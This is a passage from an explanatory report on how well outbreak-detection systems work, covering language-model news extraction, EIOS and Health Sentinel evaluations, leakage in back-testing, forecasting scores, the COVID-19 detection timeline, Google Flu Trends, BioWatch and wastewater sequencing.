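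*The Digital Health Perspectives*, a July 2026 report from the Joint Research Centre, still recommends combining several models for reliability. It lists invented facts and slow updating of knowledge among the remaining weaknesses. The centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential*, published in August 2026, describes exploratory research in which AI helped combine scattered outbreak information faster than manual review. The centre wants human oversight in place before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance.

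In *Media-Derived Epidemic Intelligence for Avian Influenza*, Paudyal, Deschinkel and colleagues applied one model to a much larger collection, 85,381 news items about bird flu in 28 European countries between January 2021 and January 2026. They used a version of Qwen 2.5, an open Chinese model from 2024, that was small enough to run on their own computers. It kept 43,416 items as relevant. Compared with one expert's labels for 400 articles in several languages, the model's relevance decisions had a recall of 90% and a precision of 80%. If those rates held for the whole collection, the model discarded nearly 4,000 relevant articles. It may still have missed few outbreaks, because several articles often cover the same one.

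The table gives precision and recall for the details that the two systems extracted.

| Detail | Consoli and colleagues: precision | Recall | Paudyal and colleagues: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease name | 79% | 99% | – | – |
| Country | 99% | 93% | 92% | 83% |
| Date | 93% | 81% | 92% | 83% |
| Number of cases | 79% | 59% | – | – |
| City and region | – | – | 73% | 52% |
| Species | – | – | 66% | 58% |

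Both systems did best on details that an article usually states once and plainly, such as the country. An article may contain several case counts, for suspected and confirmed cases or for different dates, and the software has to choose the right one. Newer and larger models would probably do better on all of these tasks, but none of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026.

The bird flu system also has no category for human infections, which Paudyal and colleagues left out because they were outside the system's scope. It sorts relevant articles into wild-bird warnings, farm outbreaks and policy changes, so its recall for human infections is zero, and better reading would not raise it. Someone who reused the system to watch for a pandemic would have to add the category first.

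Extracting information accurately did not make outbreaks easy to predict either. When Paudyal and colleagues used the extracted information to predict official outbreaks at country level, the area under the ROC curve was 0.63 for France and 0.70 for Germany (0.5 is chance). They also report that outbreak dates taken from the media preceded official notifications by 13 to 14 days. But an article can describe birds that died a week before it appeared, so an alert could not necessarily have gone out two weeks early.

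### What the missing 5% may contain

Suppose a collection contains 200 relevant documents, of which 190 concern familiar developments and ten concern something new. A system that finds all 190 and none of the ten has a recall of 95%. A system that misses ten documents at random has the same recall, but would usually find nine or ten of the new ones.

AIDOC is prone to the first pattern because it looks for documents that resemble those already found. The Observatory's scan of quantum technologies is the clearest example. Analysts had marked 254 of 1,262 news articles as relevant, including some about distant and speculative medical uses. The basic ranking did no better than random order, and the version with a language model saved 29% of the reading at 95% recall. When Schmidt and colleagues removed the distant and only indirectly relevant articles from the list of correct answers, leaving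 168, the saving rose to 50%. The removed articles had caused most of the errors.

They explain that technologies close to approval are easier to rank because their regulatory and clinical records use consistent terms. A health service is also most likely to know about these technologies already. A horizon scan exists largely to find less familiar ones, so the ranking was weakest on the articles that may have mattered most.

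In a collection of 343 papers on genetic engineering, the basic ranking saved 50% of the reading at 95% recall, and the last of the 45 relevant papers appeared, on average, 53% of the way down the list. Adding the classifier and the language model left the saving almost unchanged at 49%, but the last relevant paper now appeared 83% of the way down. The saving at 95% recall doesn't reflect this delay because it requires finding only 43 of the 45 papers. A likely cause of the delay is that the language model wrongly rejected a relevant paper, since papers it rejects generally rank below every paper it accepts.

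Evaluators could report recall separately for unusual documents, but they seldom have enough of these to measure it reliably. A system that misses a quarter of such documents still has about a 6% chance of finding all ten in a test that includes ten.

### Answers that the model may already know

*Back-testing* means running a system on past data as if the outcome were still unknown. Evaluators like it because they don't have to wait for the results. But a language model may have learned the outcome in training, a problem researchers call *leakage*.

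Suppose an evaluator gives a model trained in 2024 the news from December 2019 and asks which items are worrying. The model will probably pick out the reports of pneumonia in Wuhan, since its training data include many later articles about COVID-19. The evaluator cannot tell whether it would have picked them out without that knowledge. The evaluator can tell the model to ignore everything after 2019, but nobody can check that it has done so. Removing names and dates helps somewhat, but the model may still recognise the event, and a real analyst might have used the missing details.

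The cleanest solution is to test only on events after the model's training cutoff. However, that period is short, contains few serious events, and gets shorter with each new model. An evaluator can also compare results on events before and after the cutoff. Much worse results on the later events suggest that the model was relying on memory, although those events may have been harder.

Leakage affects some tests much more than others. GPT-5 mini's training data run to the end of May 2024, and the Observatory's scans date from 2024 or earlier, so the training data may have covered some of the technologies. That would have helped only a little, because the model had to judge whether a document met the scan's criteria, not whether the technology later succeeded. PandemIQ Llama's extra training data run to April 2024 and include reports from WHO and national health agencies. These data may cover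 some of the outbreaks in its test, and Yang and colleagues do not describe a check for overlap. Most answers were in the test reports, but the training data could help with a detail that a report only implied.

Memory is more likely to inflate scores on BackTrend, a test of research forecasting, because the correct answers are research directions that later grew, which a model may have seen in training. The best system's F1 was 10.1%, so memory probably did not help much. But if a newer model scored 60%, the evaluators would have to rule out memory before crediting it with foresight.

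Search engines can also cause leakage. Paudyal and colleagues collected part of their five years of news through Google News. A search for old articles may favour those that later events made prominent, and it cannot return pages that publishers have since deleted. A system running in 2021 would have read a different and probably messier set of articles.

### Labels record what people noticed

Even without leakage, these tests measure agreement with the people who made the labels. One analyst labelled each of the Observatory's scans, and one expert labelled the bird flu articles. If an analyst missed an early sign and labelled the document "irrelevant", the test counts a system's flag on that document as a false alarm.

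Suppose 100 documents in a collection are relevant and the analyst found 80 of them. A system that finds 76 of those 80 has a measured recall of 95%. Its true recall could be anywhere from 76%, if it finds none of the other 20, to 96%, if it finds them all. A system trained on the analyst's choices is likely to be nearer the bottom of that range, because it learns to miss the same kinds of documents. To estimate the true recall, someone would have to read a sample of the documents that both the analyst and the system rejected.

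Small decisions about the answer key can also change a score considerably. Recall for species in the bird flu test rose from 40% to 58% when Paudyal and colleagues added French and German synonyms, such as *volailles* for poultry, to the scoring dictionary. The model's answers had been right, but the first dictionary did not include them.

The funding study treated the committee's decisions as the correct answers. This is a reasonable way to test software meant to save the committee time, but not software meant to find good proposals that committees tend to reject, because every such find would lower its precision. Tests of risk detection have the same weakness. They can show that software finds the risks experts would have found, only faster, but they rarely show whether it finds any that experts would have missed.

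### Forecasting questions that nobody can answer yet

Evaluators can avoid leakage by asking a model to forecast events that have not happened yet, since the outcomes cannot be in its training data. They record the model's probabilities and score them once the outcomes are known. Because the outcomes replace expert labels, the model can get credit for being right when the experts are wrong.

ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, works this way. It regularly tests language models on new questions. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and software generates the others from data series such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. In its first published results, people with outstanding forecasting records did better than the best language models. Those models are now more than two years old, so the result is a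 poor guide to current ones.

Forecasting tests of this kind commonly use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Averaged over many questions, this score barely distinguishes good forecasts of rare dangers from bad ones. Suppose each of a large set of disasters has a 1% chance of happening. A forecaster who correctly answers 1% every time will average 0.0099, and one who calls every disaster impossible will average 0.01. Evaluators would need a huge number of questions to tell them apart. The logarithmic score, which penalizes false certainty more heavily, would separate them at the first disaster because it gives an infinite penalty when an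 event forecast as impossible happens.

Forecasting questions also don't test the first step of detection, which is noticing a possible risk, because somebody has to do that before writing the question. Asking a model in November 2019 whether a new coronavirus would cause a pandemic within a year would have given it a large hint. Without the question, it would have had to pick out the subject from everything else in the news. Software can generate questions about every disease and country in a database, but the database won't include a disease that nobody has identified.

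An evaluator could instead ask a model to write a list of emerging risks, seal the list and check it years later. Grading would then be difficult, because a long enough list will contain something that resembles almost any later event. The evaluator would have to limit the number of entries and decide in advance how specific each must be to count.

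## News-scanning systems for outbreaks in daily use

Tests on labelled documents measure how well software sorts text that has already been collected. A health agency's ability to detect outbreaks through daily news scanning also depends on which sources it follows, how often its staff check them and what they choose to report. Evaluations of working systems can account for all of this, but their results depend heavily on the list of outbreaks used for comparison.

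### How EIOS works

WHO developed Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) with the Joint Research Centre. The system gathers and sorts articles, and the agencies that use it decide which ones describe a real danger.

According to *Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022*, EIOS monitors around 15,000 public sources, including news sites, social media and scientific papers. Software labels each article using more than 600 categories, covering diseases, variants and public health measures. It also picks out place names, works out which place each one refers to (Tripoli, for example, could be in Libya or Lebanon) and links it to a geographical database.

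The categories rely on keywords, so somebody has to create each one. In a newsletter to users, EIOS (2025) listed human metapneumovirus among its new categories for the first half of the year, although scientists had identified this respiratory virus in 2001. Before the category existed, an analyst who filtered articles by disease would have had to find reports about the virus another way, such as by symptom.

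Each agency sets up its own "boards", which are saved filters for particular sources, categories, places or languages. Analysts read the articles on a board and can pin, flag or export them, as *The World Health Organization’s public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes. Two agencies using EIOS can therefore see very different articles. The Korean agency's board collected about 9,000 items every two weeks in 2023, while the board at Germany's national public health institute collected about 1,100. EIOS has no single recall figure because each board has its own, and what an agency detects also depends on the people reading the board.

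### Version 2.0 and the 24-hour goal

Users received version 2.0 of EIOS at the end of September 2025, and WHO launched it in Berlin on 13 October. According to the November newsletter (EIOS, 2025), the new version adds artificial intelligence, new data sources and a more intuitive multilingual interface. Health Tech World reports that the rebuilt platform can also handle more sources and users. The next major change is a single set of categories for all users. This should make it easier for agencies to work together, but a disease missing from the shared set would be missing for everyone.

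The evaluations below all used data from before version 2.0. The newer software may perform better, particularly in languages the older version handled badly.

In October 2026, WHO's Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence, which runs EIOS, set a more ambitious goal that every country should be able to detect and understand emerging health threats within 24 hours of their appearance by 2030 (WHO, 2026). At the time, more than 125 member states were using EIOS, according to allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks* (2026).

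The difficulty of meeting this goal depends on what counts as a threat's "appearance". If it means the first infection, news scanning alone cannot meet the goal for most diseases, because the first patient may not feel ill for several days and journalists usually report an outbreak only after several people have fallen ill. The existing 7-1-7 target, which EIOS users from the Western Pacific discussed at a workshop in September 2025, allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the first response. The new goal would cut the time allowed for detection to one day. EIOS is one of five programmes in the Hub's strategy. Another strengthens countries' ability to identify pathogens by genetic sequencing, which is probably necessary to "understand" a new disease so quickly.

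The goal is much more realistic if "appearance" means the first public report, but agencies would still have to change how they work. The German team checked its board once each weekday morning, so it didn't see an article published on a Friday afternoon until Monday.

### Two weeks at the Robert Koch Institute

*Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated how the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute, uses EIOS. The institute has a team of six officers who watch for health threats abroad that could affect Germany. The team's EIOS board showed every article from 56 sources that the team had read by hand before switching to EIOS. The officer on duty also checked sources that EIOS cannot access, such as the European Union's confidential early warning system.

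For ten working days in July 2023, the officer worked as usual while an evaluator screened a second board with more than 1,000 medical, official, scientific and non-governmental sources. The team reported 20 signals. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues then checked whether each had appeared on either board by the time of that day's screening.

| | Team's board | Larger board |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 56 | over 1,000 |
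| Articles in two weeks | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals present, out of 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Recall | 75% | 80% |
| 95% confidence interval | 53–88% | 58–92% |
| Signals per 1,000 articles | 13.2 | 0.5 |

The larger board contained one more signal than the team's own board, but also 34,408 more articles. If an officer spent ten seconds on each headline, reading the team's board would take about 20 minutes a day and reading the larger one nearly ten hours. The extra sources also carried signals earlier, by a median of half a day.

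The confidence intervals are wide because there were only 20 signals. The true recall of the team's board on such signals could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly nine in ten. The boards differed by only one signal, and another fortnight could easily have produced a difference of three or none. The difference in workload is much more certain.

The researchers calculated both precision figures by dividing the number of signals by the number of articles, so if 20 articles covered one outbreak, only one counted as a success. Counting every relevant article would have produced higher figures. An officer can skip the 19 repeats quickly, but the larger board still had about 2,200 articles per signal, compared with 76 on the team's own board.

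Four of the 20 signals were on neither board at screening time. They reached the team through restricted official channels, two of them through the European early warning system. Three of the four appeared in EIOS later, so most of these misses were delays.

The evaluation also found that only 35 of the team's 56 sources were still active in December 2023, which the team had not noticed. EIOS marked five of the others as inactive. It still listed the remaining 16 as active, although the system had no articles from them from before July or since. The team did not routinely check whether its sources still worked, and an officer reading the board would have had no reason to notice that some were missing, because a source that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to report.

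### A reference list the team made itself

The 75% recall is probably too high, because the reference list consisted of signals that the team itself had reported. If there were 30 relevant threats during those two weeks and the team never learned of ten of them, the board would have carried 15 of 30, or 50%, but the evaluation would still show 15 of 20. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that recall might well have been lower with a different list.

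This choice may also have understated the value of the extra sources. If the larger board included some of the ten unknown threats but the team's report left them out, they did not count in the board's favor. The finding that 1,000 more sources add almost nothing therefore applies to the kinds of threat that the team already reports.

The recall figure also doesn't measure whether officers noticed a signal, which counted as present if any article on the board mentioned it. The researchers note that what the team detects sometimes depends on who is on duty, despite written criteria and a daily meeting.

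Some of the team's other data allow a rough check against a different list. German health authorities hold a weekly teleconference on infectious diseases, and its organisers can add international signals from other sources. The team reported 223 signals between February and August 2023. The organisers presented 27 of them, plus nine international signals that had not come from the team. The team therefore supplied 27 of these 36 signals, again 75%. This list isn't fully independent, since the organisers worked partly from the team's weekly report. The team may also have seen some of the nine and judged them unimportant.

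Five of the six officers agreed that EIOS enables early detection, but only two agreed that its signals lead to public health action. They disagreed partly about what counts as action. Some thought informing a ministry was enough, while others counted only what the ministry did next.

### Results from other countries

In the South Korean study, Kim and colleagues used WHO's postings as the reference list. Of the 15 events that the agency and WHO both recorded, Korean staff found eight before WHO posted them. The lead ranged from five days for avian influenza in China to 41 days for dengue in Chad.

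Six of the seven events that the agency learned of from WHO's site were influenza viruses from birds or other animals, reported by countries including Brazil, China and the United States. The seventh was vaccine-derived polio in Tanzania. The eight events that staff found first were mostly outbreaks that local journalists could notice without laboratory results, such as dengue in Bangladesh, diphtheria in Guinea and botulism in France. An animal influenza virus is hard to recognise without a laboratory test, so a government may well know about it before any journalist does. The pattern is weak, with only 15 events, but it is worrying because a new strain of influenza from animals is among the most likely causes of a pandemic.

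In the Korean data, staff kept 717 signals from about 19,000 items in June but only 449 from about 20,900 in October. There may have been fewer outbreaks in the autumn, or staff may have become stricter or more tired. To find out which, someone would have to reread a sample of the items that staff rejected.

The most encouraging figure comes from WHO's African region. *Building the future of public health intelligence* (Medialdea Carrera, El Sabri and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation that found that EIOS was the first to detect nearly 50% of the public health events reported there between 2018 and 2023, before any official notification to WHO. This suggests that WHO would have learned of many events later without news scanning. However, several of the evaluators work for WHO, which runs EIOS. The figure also covers only events that WHO eventually learned about. It leaves out outbreaks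 that neither the press nor the government reported, which are probably most common in places where both are weak.

WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO, 2025) studied 17 countries and compared who first reported each event before staff trained on EIOS and in the year after. The share of events that national authorities detected and reported first rose from 68% to 85%. The share fell in countries that used EIOS little or not at all after the training. This supports the view that EIOS helped, because a general improvement across the region would have raised the share in those countries too.

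The groups in this comparison were tiny, with four frequent users, three moderate users, five occasional users, three minimal users and two countries that did not use the system. Each country also chose how much to use EIOS, and a health ministry that was already improving may have been more likely to adopt it. The reporting delays fit this explanation about as well as they fit an effect of EIOS. Frequent users cut their delays from 14 to 11 days, while occasional users cut theirs from 13 to 7. If EIOS had caused the gains, the frequent users should have gained more. The training, or other changes during the COVID-19 years, may explain part of the improvement.

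Of these evaluations, only the influenza study by Ganser and colleagues used a reference list of outbreaks independent of both the news and the scanning team, because it relied on laboratory counts. In that study, changes in the number of news reports rarely revealed an outbreak within two weeks of its start. In 15 countries, the typical EIOS alert came more than halfway through the outbreak.

Results varied widely between countries. HealthMap's reports matched every influenza outbreak in the United States, typically with 94% of the outbreak still to come. In India they matched 55% of outbreaks, typically with half of the outbreak still to come. Detection tended to be earlier in countries with more news reports. EIOS covered only about two years of the study, so its figures for single countries sometimes rest on two or three outbreaks.

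Seasonal influenza is a hard test for news scanning because journalists have little reason to report the start of something that happens every winter. They would probably report a cluster of unexplained deaths sooner. The study is therefore good evidence that counting reports works badly, particularly in poorer countries, but weaker evidence about how quickly analysts reading the articles would notice a new disease.

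### Health Sentinel in India

India's National Centre for Disease Control has used a more automated system since April 2022. Pant, Grandhe and colleagues built it at Wadhwani AI, an Indian non-profit, with staff from the centre, and describe it in *Health Sentinel* (2025). The system searches for reports of 122 human and animal diseases in 13 languages.

Health Sentinel collects pages from a public news archive, from Google Alerts and from its own crawlers, which cover regional sites that the other two miss. It reads only each page's title and short description, because the full text is usually mixed with advertisements. A list of blocked websites removes most foreign news. A classifier then discards articles that do not report a health event, such as a list of ways to avoid dengue during the monsoon. About 87% of the articles that reach the classifier are irrelevant.

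The software translates the remaining articles into English and drops any that do not mention both a disease and a place in India. A language model extracts the disease, the place and the number of cases or deaths. If it finds no event, a second prompt has it search again for events reported without numbers. The system then groups reports of the same event from the same day and passes them to the centre's experts.

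By 2025 Health Sentinel had processed over 300 million articles and identified more than 95,000 unique events, or about one for every 3,200 articles. Experts had shortlisted about 3,500 of these events, fewer than 4%, as potential outbreaks. On an average day, the system reduces 375,000 articles to about 150 events, which a small team can read.

The 4% is not a reliable measure of precision. Pant and colleagues explain that many of the rejected events were real but expected, such as a seasonal disease in its usual season or one that is always present in the area. Others were duplicates that the system failed to group.

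The best evidence of a benefit is that the surveillance unit published 150% more events than in earlier years, when people scanned the media by hand. Health Sentinel had extracted 96% of the events that the unit published in 2024, and staff found the other 4% by scanning manually. The 96% does not measure the system's recall, because it covers only events that the unit found, mostly by using Health Sentinel. If staff spend less time searching by hand, this percentage can rise even if the system finds no more outbreaks, and it would reach 100% if they stopped searching manually.

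Tests of individual steps show more about what the system might miss. Pant and colleagues tested language models on 1,005 articles that human scanners had collected before the system existed. GPT-4o mini, the best model overall, found at least one event in 92% of the relevant articles. Two smaller open models were less accurate on details but found at least one event in 95% and 96% of them. For early warning, it may be better to use a model that misses fewer relevant articles, since experts can correct a wrong number later.

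The classifier had a recall of about 96% in every language, but this figure may be optimistic for the 12 Indian languages. The developers labelled 34,527 English articles and machine-translated them to make the datasets for the other languages. Journalists writing in Assamese or Urdu may describe illness in ways that translated English does not.

The system would also be more likely to miss an unknown disease, because an article has to pass the disease filter before it reaches the language model. WHO's example of a press report, in which 25 villagers die in a week, names no disease and could be discarded at this step. If an article passes the filter, the language model can label the event as "others" when the disease isn't on the list of 122. In one test, GPT-4o mini correctly identified a "mysterious disease" in the town of Eluru that an older method had missed.

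### BEACON and EPIWATCH

Two university systems, BEACON and EPIWATCH, combine automated scanning with human experts. BEACON's developers tested its language model, but neither those tests nor BEACON's own anniversary figures can be used to estimate what share of outbreaks the system detects.

EPIWATCH, from the University of New South Wales in Sydney, searches news and other public sources for reports of outbreaks, including descriptions of symptoms without a diagnosis. Most published assessments of it come from the team that runs it. In these assessments, researchers often start with a known outbreak and search EPIWATCH's records for earlier reports. This can show that useful information was available before an official announcement. But the researchers know which outbreak to look for, whereas an analyst at the time would have seen the same report among many about illnesses that didn't become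 outbreaks.

### Did AI spot COVID-19 first?

The best-known success story for AI in outbreak detection is BlueDot, a Toronto company that scans news in many languages and combines it with airline data. In January 2020, press reports credited its software with warning of the Wuhan outbreak nine days before WHO, but the timeline in public accounts by WHO, the companies and journalists is less dramatic.

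| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health authority sends hospitals an urgent notice about pneumonia of unknown cause, and copies spread on social media |
| 30 December, 11:12 pm in Boston | HealthMap issues an automated alert |
| 30 December, 11:59 pm in Boston | ProMED, the expert-moderated mailing list, posts a request for information |
| 31 December | Wuhan's health authority publishes a statement about 27 cases, WHO's office in China finds it, EIOS picks up the ProMED post, and BlueDot alerts its clients |
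| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China for information |
| 5 January | WHO publishes its first outbreak notice |
| 9 January | WHO issues a statement on the discovery of a new coronavirus |

The nine days are the gap between BlueDot's message to its clients on 31 December and WHO's statement of 9 January. But WHO also learned of the outbreak on 31 December, and it published a notice on 5 January. Comparing a private alert with a later public statement makes the software look much faster than it was. BlueDot's clients may still have benefited, because they received a direct warning while WHO was checking the facts.

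HealthMap has the strongest claim to the first automated alert about COVID-19, but its alert came only 47 minutes before ProMED's post. Marjorie Pollack, the epidemiologist who wrote that post, had already been working on it for hours after a contact told her about the messages on Chinese social media. Her post explained why the cases deserved attention. The Associated Press reported in February 2020 that HealthMap's alert was brief and that the software rated its seriousness as three out of five, so a busy analyst might have left it for later.

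All of these systems detected the outbreak within about a day of the leaked notice, but the notice existed only because doctors in Wuhan had already recognised an unusual pneumonia and reported it. Patients had been falling ill since at least the first half of December. Every system therefore detected the outbreak more than two weeks after the first known patients fell ill, and would have missed a 24-hour goal measured from that point.

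EIOS no longer receives new posts from ProMED, which was its route to news of the Wuhan outbreak. The EIOS team told users in 2025 that the posts had stopped arriving after ProMED moved to paid subscriptions. Without ProMED, WHO would probably still have learned of the Wuhan outbreak on the same day, because its office in China found the official statement separately, but in another outbreak the local authority might not publish a statement.

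### Canada's missing alert

In Canada, by contrast, staff saw the news in time but the system issued no alert. The country's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which began in the 1990s, was one of the first systems to scan the world's news for outbreaks, and it became famous for picking up early reports of SARS in China in 2002. Its analysts could alert subscribers around the world when they found something serious.

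GPHIN's staff noticed the reports from Wuhan around the turn of the year and passed them on to Canadian officials, but the network never sent an international alert about the new disease. In July 2020, the Globe and Mail newspaper reported that GPHIN had issued no alerts at all since May 2019. Canada's Auditor General examined the failure in a March 2021 report, and a panel appointed by the health minister published a review later that year.

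Both reviews found that the main problem was how the public health agency managed alerts. Authority to approve them had moved to more senior managers, and the agency lacked clear procedures for deciding when to send one. The panel found no sign that GPHIN could have detected the outbreak much earlier from public sources. An alert might therefore have added little worldwide, since ProMED and others had already spread the news. But the agency would have managed alerts the same way for an outbreak that only GPHIN had noticed.

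GPHIN's software would have passed a test on the articles of December 2019, because the system collected the reports and analysts read them, but an evaluation based on alerts would have recorded a miss. The agency could not have learned what to fix from either result alone. GPHIN's news feed also remained useful to others. In 2023, South Korea found eight outbreaks before WHO listed them, three of them through articles that GPHIN had supplied to EIOS.

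### Why famous successes say little about recall

People cite SARS and COVID-19 because both became disasters and at least one system detected each early. But successes alone don't establish a system's recall, because a system that found ten outbreaks could have caught 90% of all outbreaks or 9%, depending on how many it missed.

Systems chosen after an outbreak because they gave an early alert also look better than they are. Suppose 20 scanning services are running when an outbreak begins, and each has a one in five chance of noticing it in the first two days. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one notices it in that time is 99%. Some company will therefore be able to show an early alert after almost every major outbreak, even though a customer who had picked one service in advance would usually have received nothing in those two days. If the services make the same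 mistakes, the chance that at least one succeeds is lower, but the successful one will still look better than it is.

A single early alert also doesn't show how precise a system is. BlueDot's warning about Wuhan was valuable if its clients received a few such warnings a month, but much less so if they received 50 a day. To judge the system's precision, a client would need to see every alert the company sent in 2019, including those about outbreaks that faded away.

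## Search data, air sensors and genetic sequencing

News scanners can't find an outbreak until somebody has noticed it and written about it. Other systems try to detect danger without waiting for a written report, by monitoring search queries, the air in a city, or the genetic material in its sewage. These signals are indirect, so they can rise when there is no danger or stay flat when there is.

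### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were seeing doctors about influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat and no other known cause. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already collected this figure from doctors, but Google's estimates came out one to two weeks earlier, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*.

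*Social media*, a review of online outbreak surveillance, describes how Google's engineers chose the search terms. They took 50 million common queries, worked out how often people in each state searched for each one, and compared the results with CDC's figures. They then combined the 45 queries that matched best in one formula, fitted to data from 2003 to 2007. The following winter, the formula's estimates tracked CDC's figures closely, with a mean correlation of 0.97 across nine regions, according to *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*.

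In spring 2009 a new strain of H1N1 influenza started a pandemic, and Flu Trends missed its first wave in the United States. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, found that the model's correlation with CDC's figures that summer was only 0.29. Many of the model's search queries concerned complications of influenza rather than the infection itself. In September 2009 Google released a new model with more queries about the infection, and its correlation for the same summer was 0.95. The higher correlation is weak evidence that the new model could detect a new pandemic, because the engineers had built it using data from the start of this one.

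The new model then erred in the other direction, greatly overestimating influenza-like illness in the winter of 2012–13 and putting the peak three weeks late. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy, King and Vespignani, 2014) found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011. Three-week-old CDC figures were a better guide to current influenza levels than Flu Trends. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) checked national, Mid-Atlantic and New York City estimates and concluded that search data were no substitute for local clinical and laboratory surveillance. Google recalibrated the model again and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

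Researchers have offered several explanations, including overfitting, in which a model learns coincidences in its training data. Google had matched 50 million queries to only 1,152 data points, so some were bound to fit by chance, especially queries people type every winter. The engineers had already removed queries about high-school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. Lazer and colleagues called the result "part flu detector, part winter detector". Overfitting explains the 2009 failure well, since that wave came in spring, but it alone should produce errors in both directions rather than two years of overestimates.

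Google's engineers blamed the 2012–13 error on news coverage, which leads healthy people to search for influenza. That is plausible for a winter with alarming headlines, but less so for overestimates in 100 weeks out of 108. Lazer and colleagues put more weight on changes to the search engine. Google had begun suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms, and both changes could have permanently increased health searches. Outsiders couldn't test this properly because Google never published the 45 queries its model used. Several of these causes probably contributed.

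Later systems did not use a fixed formula. ARGO, which Yang, Santillana and Kou published in 2015, combines search data with the CDC's recent figures. Each week it recalculates the weight of every query using the previous two years of data, and drops queries that don't improve its estimates. If a change to the search engine doubles the searches for "cough", ARGO can adjust within weeks or months, whereas Flu Trends kept the error until somebody rebuilt the model.

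However, ARGO needs official counts to correct its estimates, and a new disease has none. It also estimates influenza-like illness, a broad category. In the studies cited by *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, between 20% and 70% of people with such symptoms tested positive for influenza. Even a perfect estimate would therefore not show whether a rise in illness came from a new virus or from known ones.

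### BioWatch

The US Department of Homeland Security started BioWatch in 2003, two years after anthrax spores sent through the mail killed five people. The programme put air samplers in more than 30 cities to detect a biological attack before anyone fell ill. Staff collect the samples by hand and take them to a laboratory, which tests for a short list of dangerous microbes using the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying chosen stretches of DNA. The process takes 12 to 36 hours. In 2015 the programme cost nearly $87 million a year, according to *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015), a report by the congressional auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

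BioWatch produced 149 mistaken detections between 2003 and 2014 (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds*, 2015). Most were for the tularemia (rabbit fever) bacterium, which shares some of its DNA with harmless close relatives.

The department objected to calling these results false positives, because the DNA that the test looked for really was in the air. The National Academies, which reviewed the programme in 2011, replied that they were false positives operationally, because none came from an attack. Both statements are correct, but a city's health officials had to decide whether to hand out antibiotics, and a precision figure for detecting the DNA is of little use for that decision.

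BioWatch's false alarm rate was very low. Its laboratories had analysed millions of samples by 2011. Even if the total through 2014 was only two million, 149 false alarms would be fewer than one per 13,000 samples. But BioWatch had no known attacks to detect, so its precision was still zero.

The Los Angeles Times reported that health officials disregarded alerts, sometimes after hours of tense deliberation. In a real attack, the first positive result would probably arrive before any patients did, so it could look just like the earlier false alarms. An official who waited for people to get sick before acting would lose the early warning the samplers are meant to provide.

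Nobody knows the system's recall either. Officials told GAO that BioWatch could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had never specified how well the equipment must perform to do so. Testers can't release live anthrax in a city, so they had used sealed chambers and harmless substitutes. The department's computer simulations didn't combine those test results into an estimate for the whole system.

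Meanwhile, the department had tried to build a "lab in a box" that would collect and analyse the air automatically in under six hours. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that the prototypes were not durable or sensitive enough in field and laboratory tests. The department cancelled the project in April 2014. GAO advised against any upgrade until the department had established what the existing system could do.

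By 2021 the department was working on a replacement that would pair particle sensors with software for detecting anomalies, while the older samplers kept running. That year, GAO warned that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can set off such sensors. The software was supposed to filter out these false alarms, but nobody had yet used it to detect biological agents in a city.

### Reading all the genetic material in a sample

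*Metagenomic sequencing* reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, whereas a PCR test detects only the organisms its makers chose. Laboratory staff filter wastewater, extract the DNA or RNA and load it into a machine that reads billions of short fragments in parallel. Software compares each fragment, called a *read*, with databases of known genomes. If the sample contained an unknown virus, its fragments would be among the reads, but someone would still have to recognise them.

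Finding human viruses by sequencing wastewater is hard because they make up so little of the material. *Sequencing the wastewater virome*, a review, cites an experiment in which fewer than 0.6% of reads were viral, even after the researchers had removed solids and bacteria. Most viruses in sewage infect bacteria or plants. In CASPER, an American wastewater sequencing network, only about one RNA read in 10,000 comes from a human virus, according to *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026).

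One way to find a new virus among them is to look for growth. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out this approach in *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021). A virus that doubles every three days becomes about five times as common in a week and 25 times as common in two. Software could detect that pattern in a sequence that matches nothing in any database. But ordinary cold and influenza viruses also multiply quickly every autumn. The project's *NAO Updates January 2025* (2025) describes a growth detector that compares reads with reference genomes, which makes detection easier but doesn't solve the problem for a virus that has no reference genome.

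*METAGENE-1* (2025) describes a machine learning model trained on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of genetic code, from wastewater in places including California and Missouri. Such a model learns which sequences are normal in sewage, so it could help flag unusual ones. Like other anomaly detectors, it would treat a virus that was already common in its training samples as normal.

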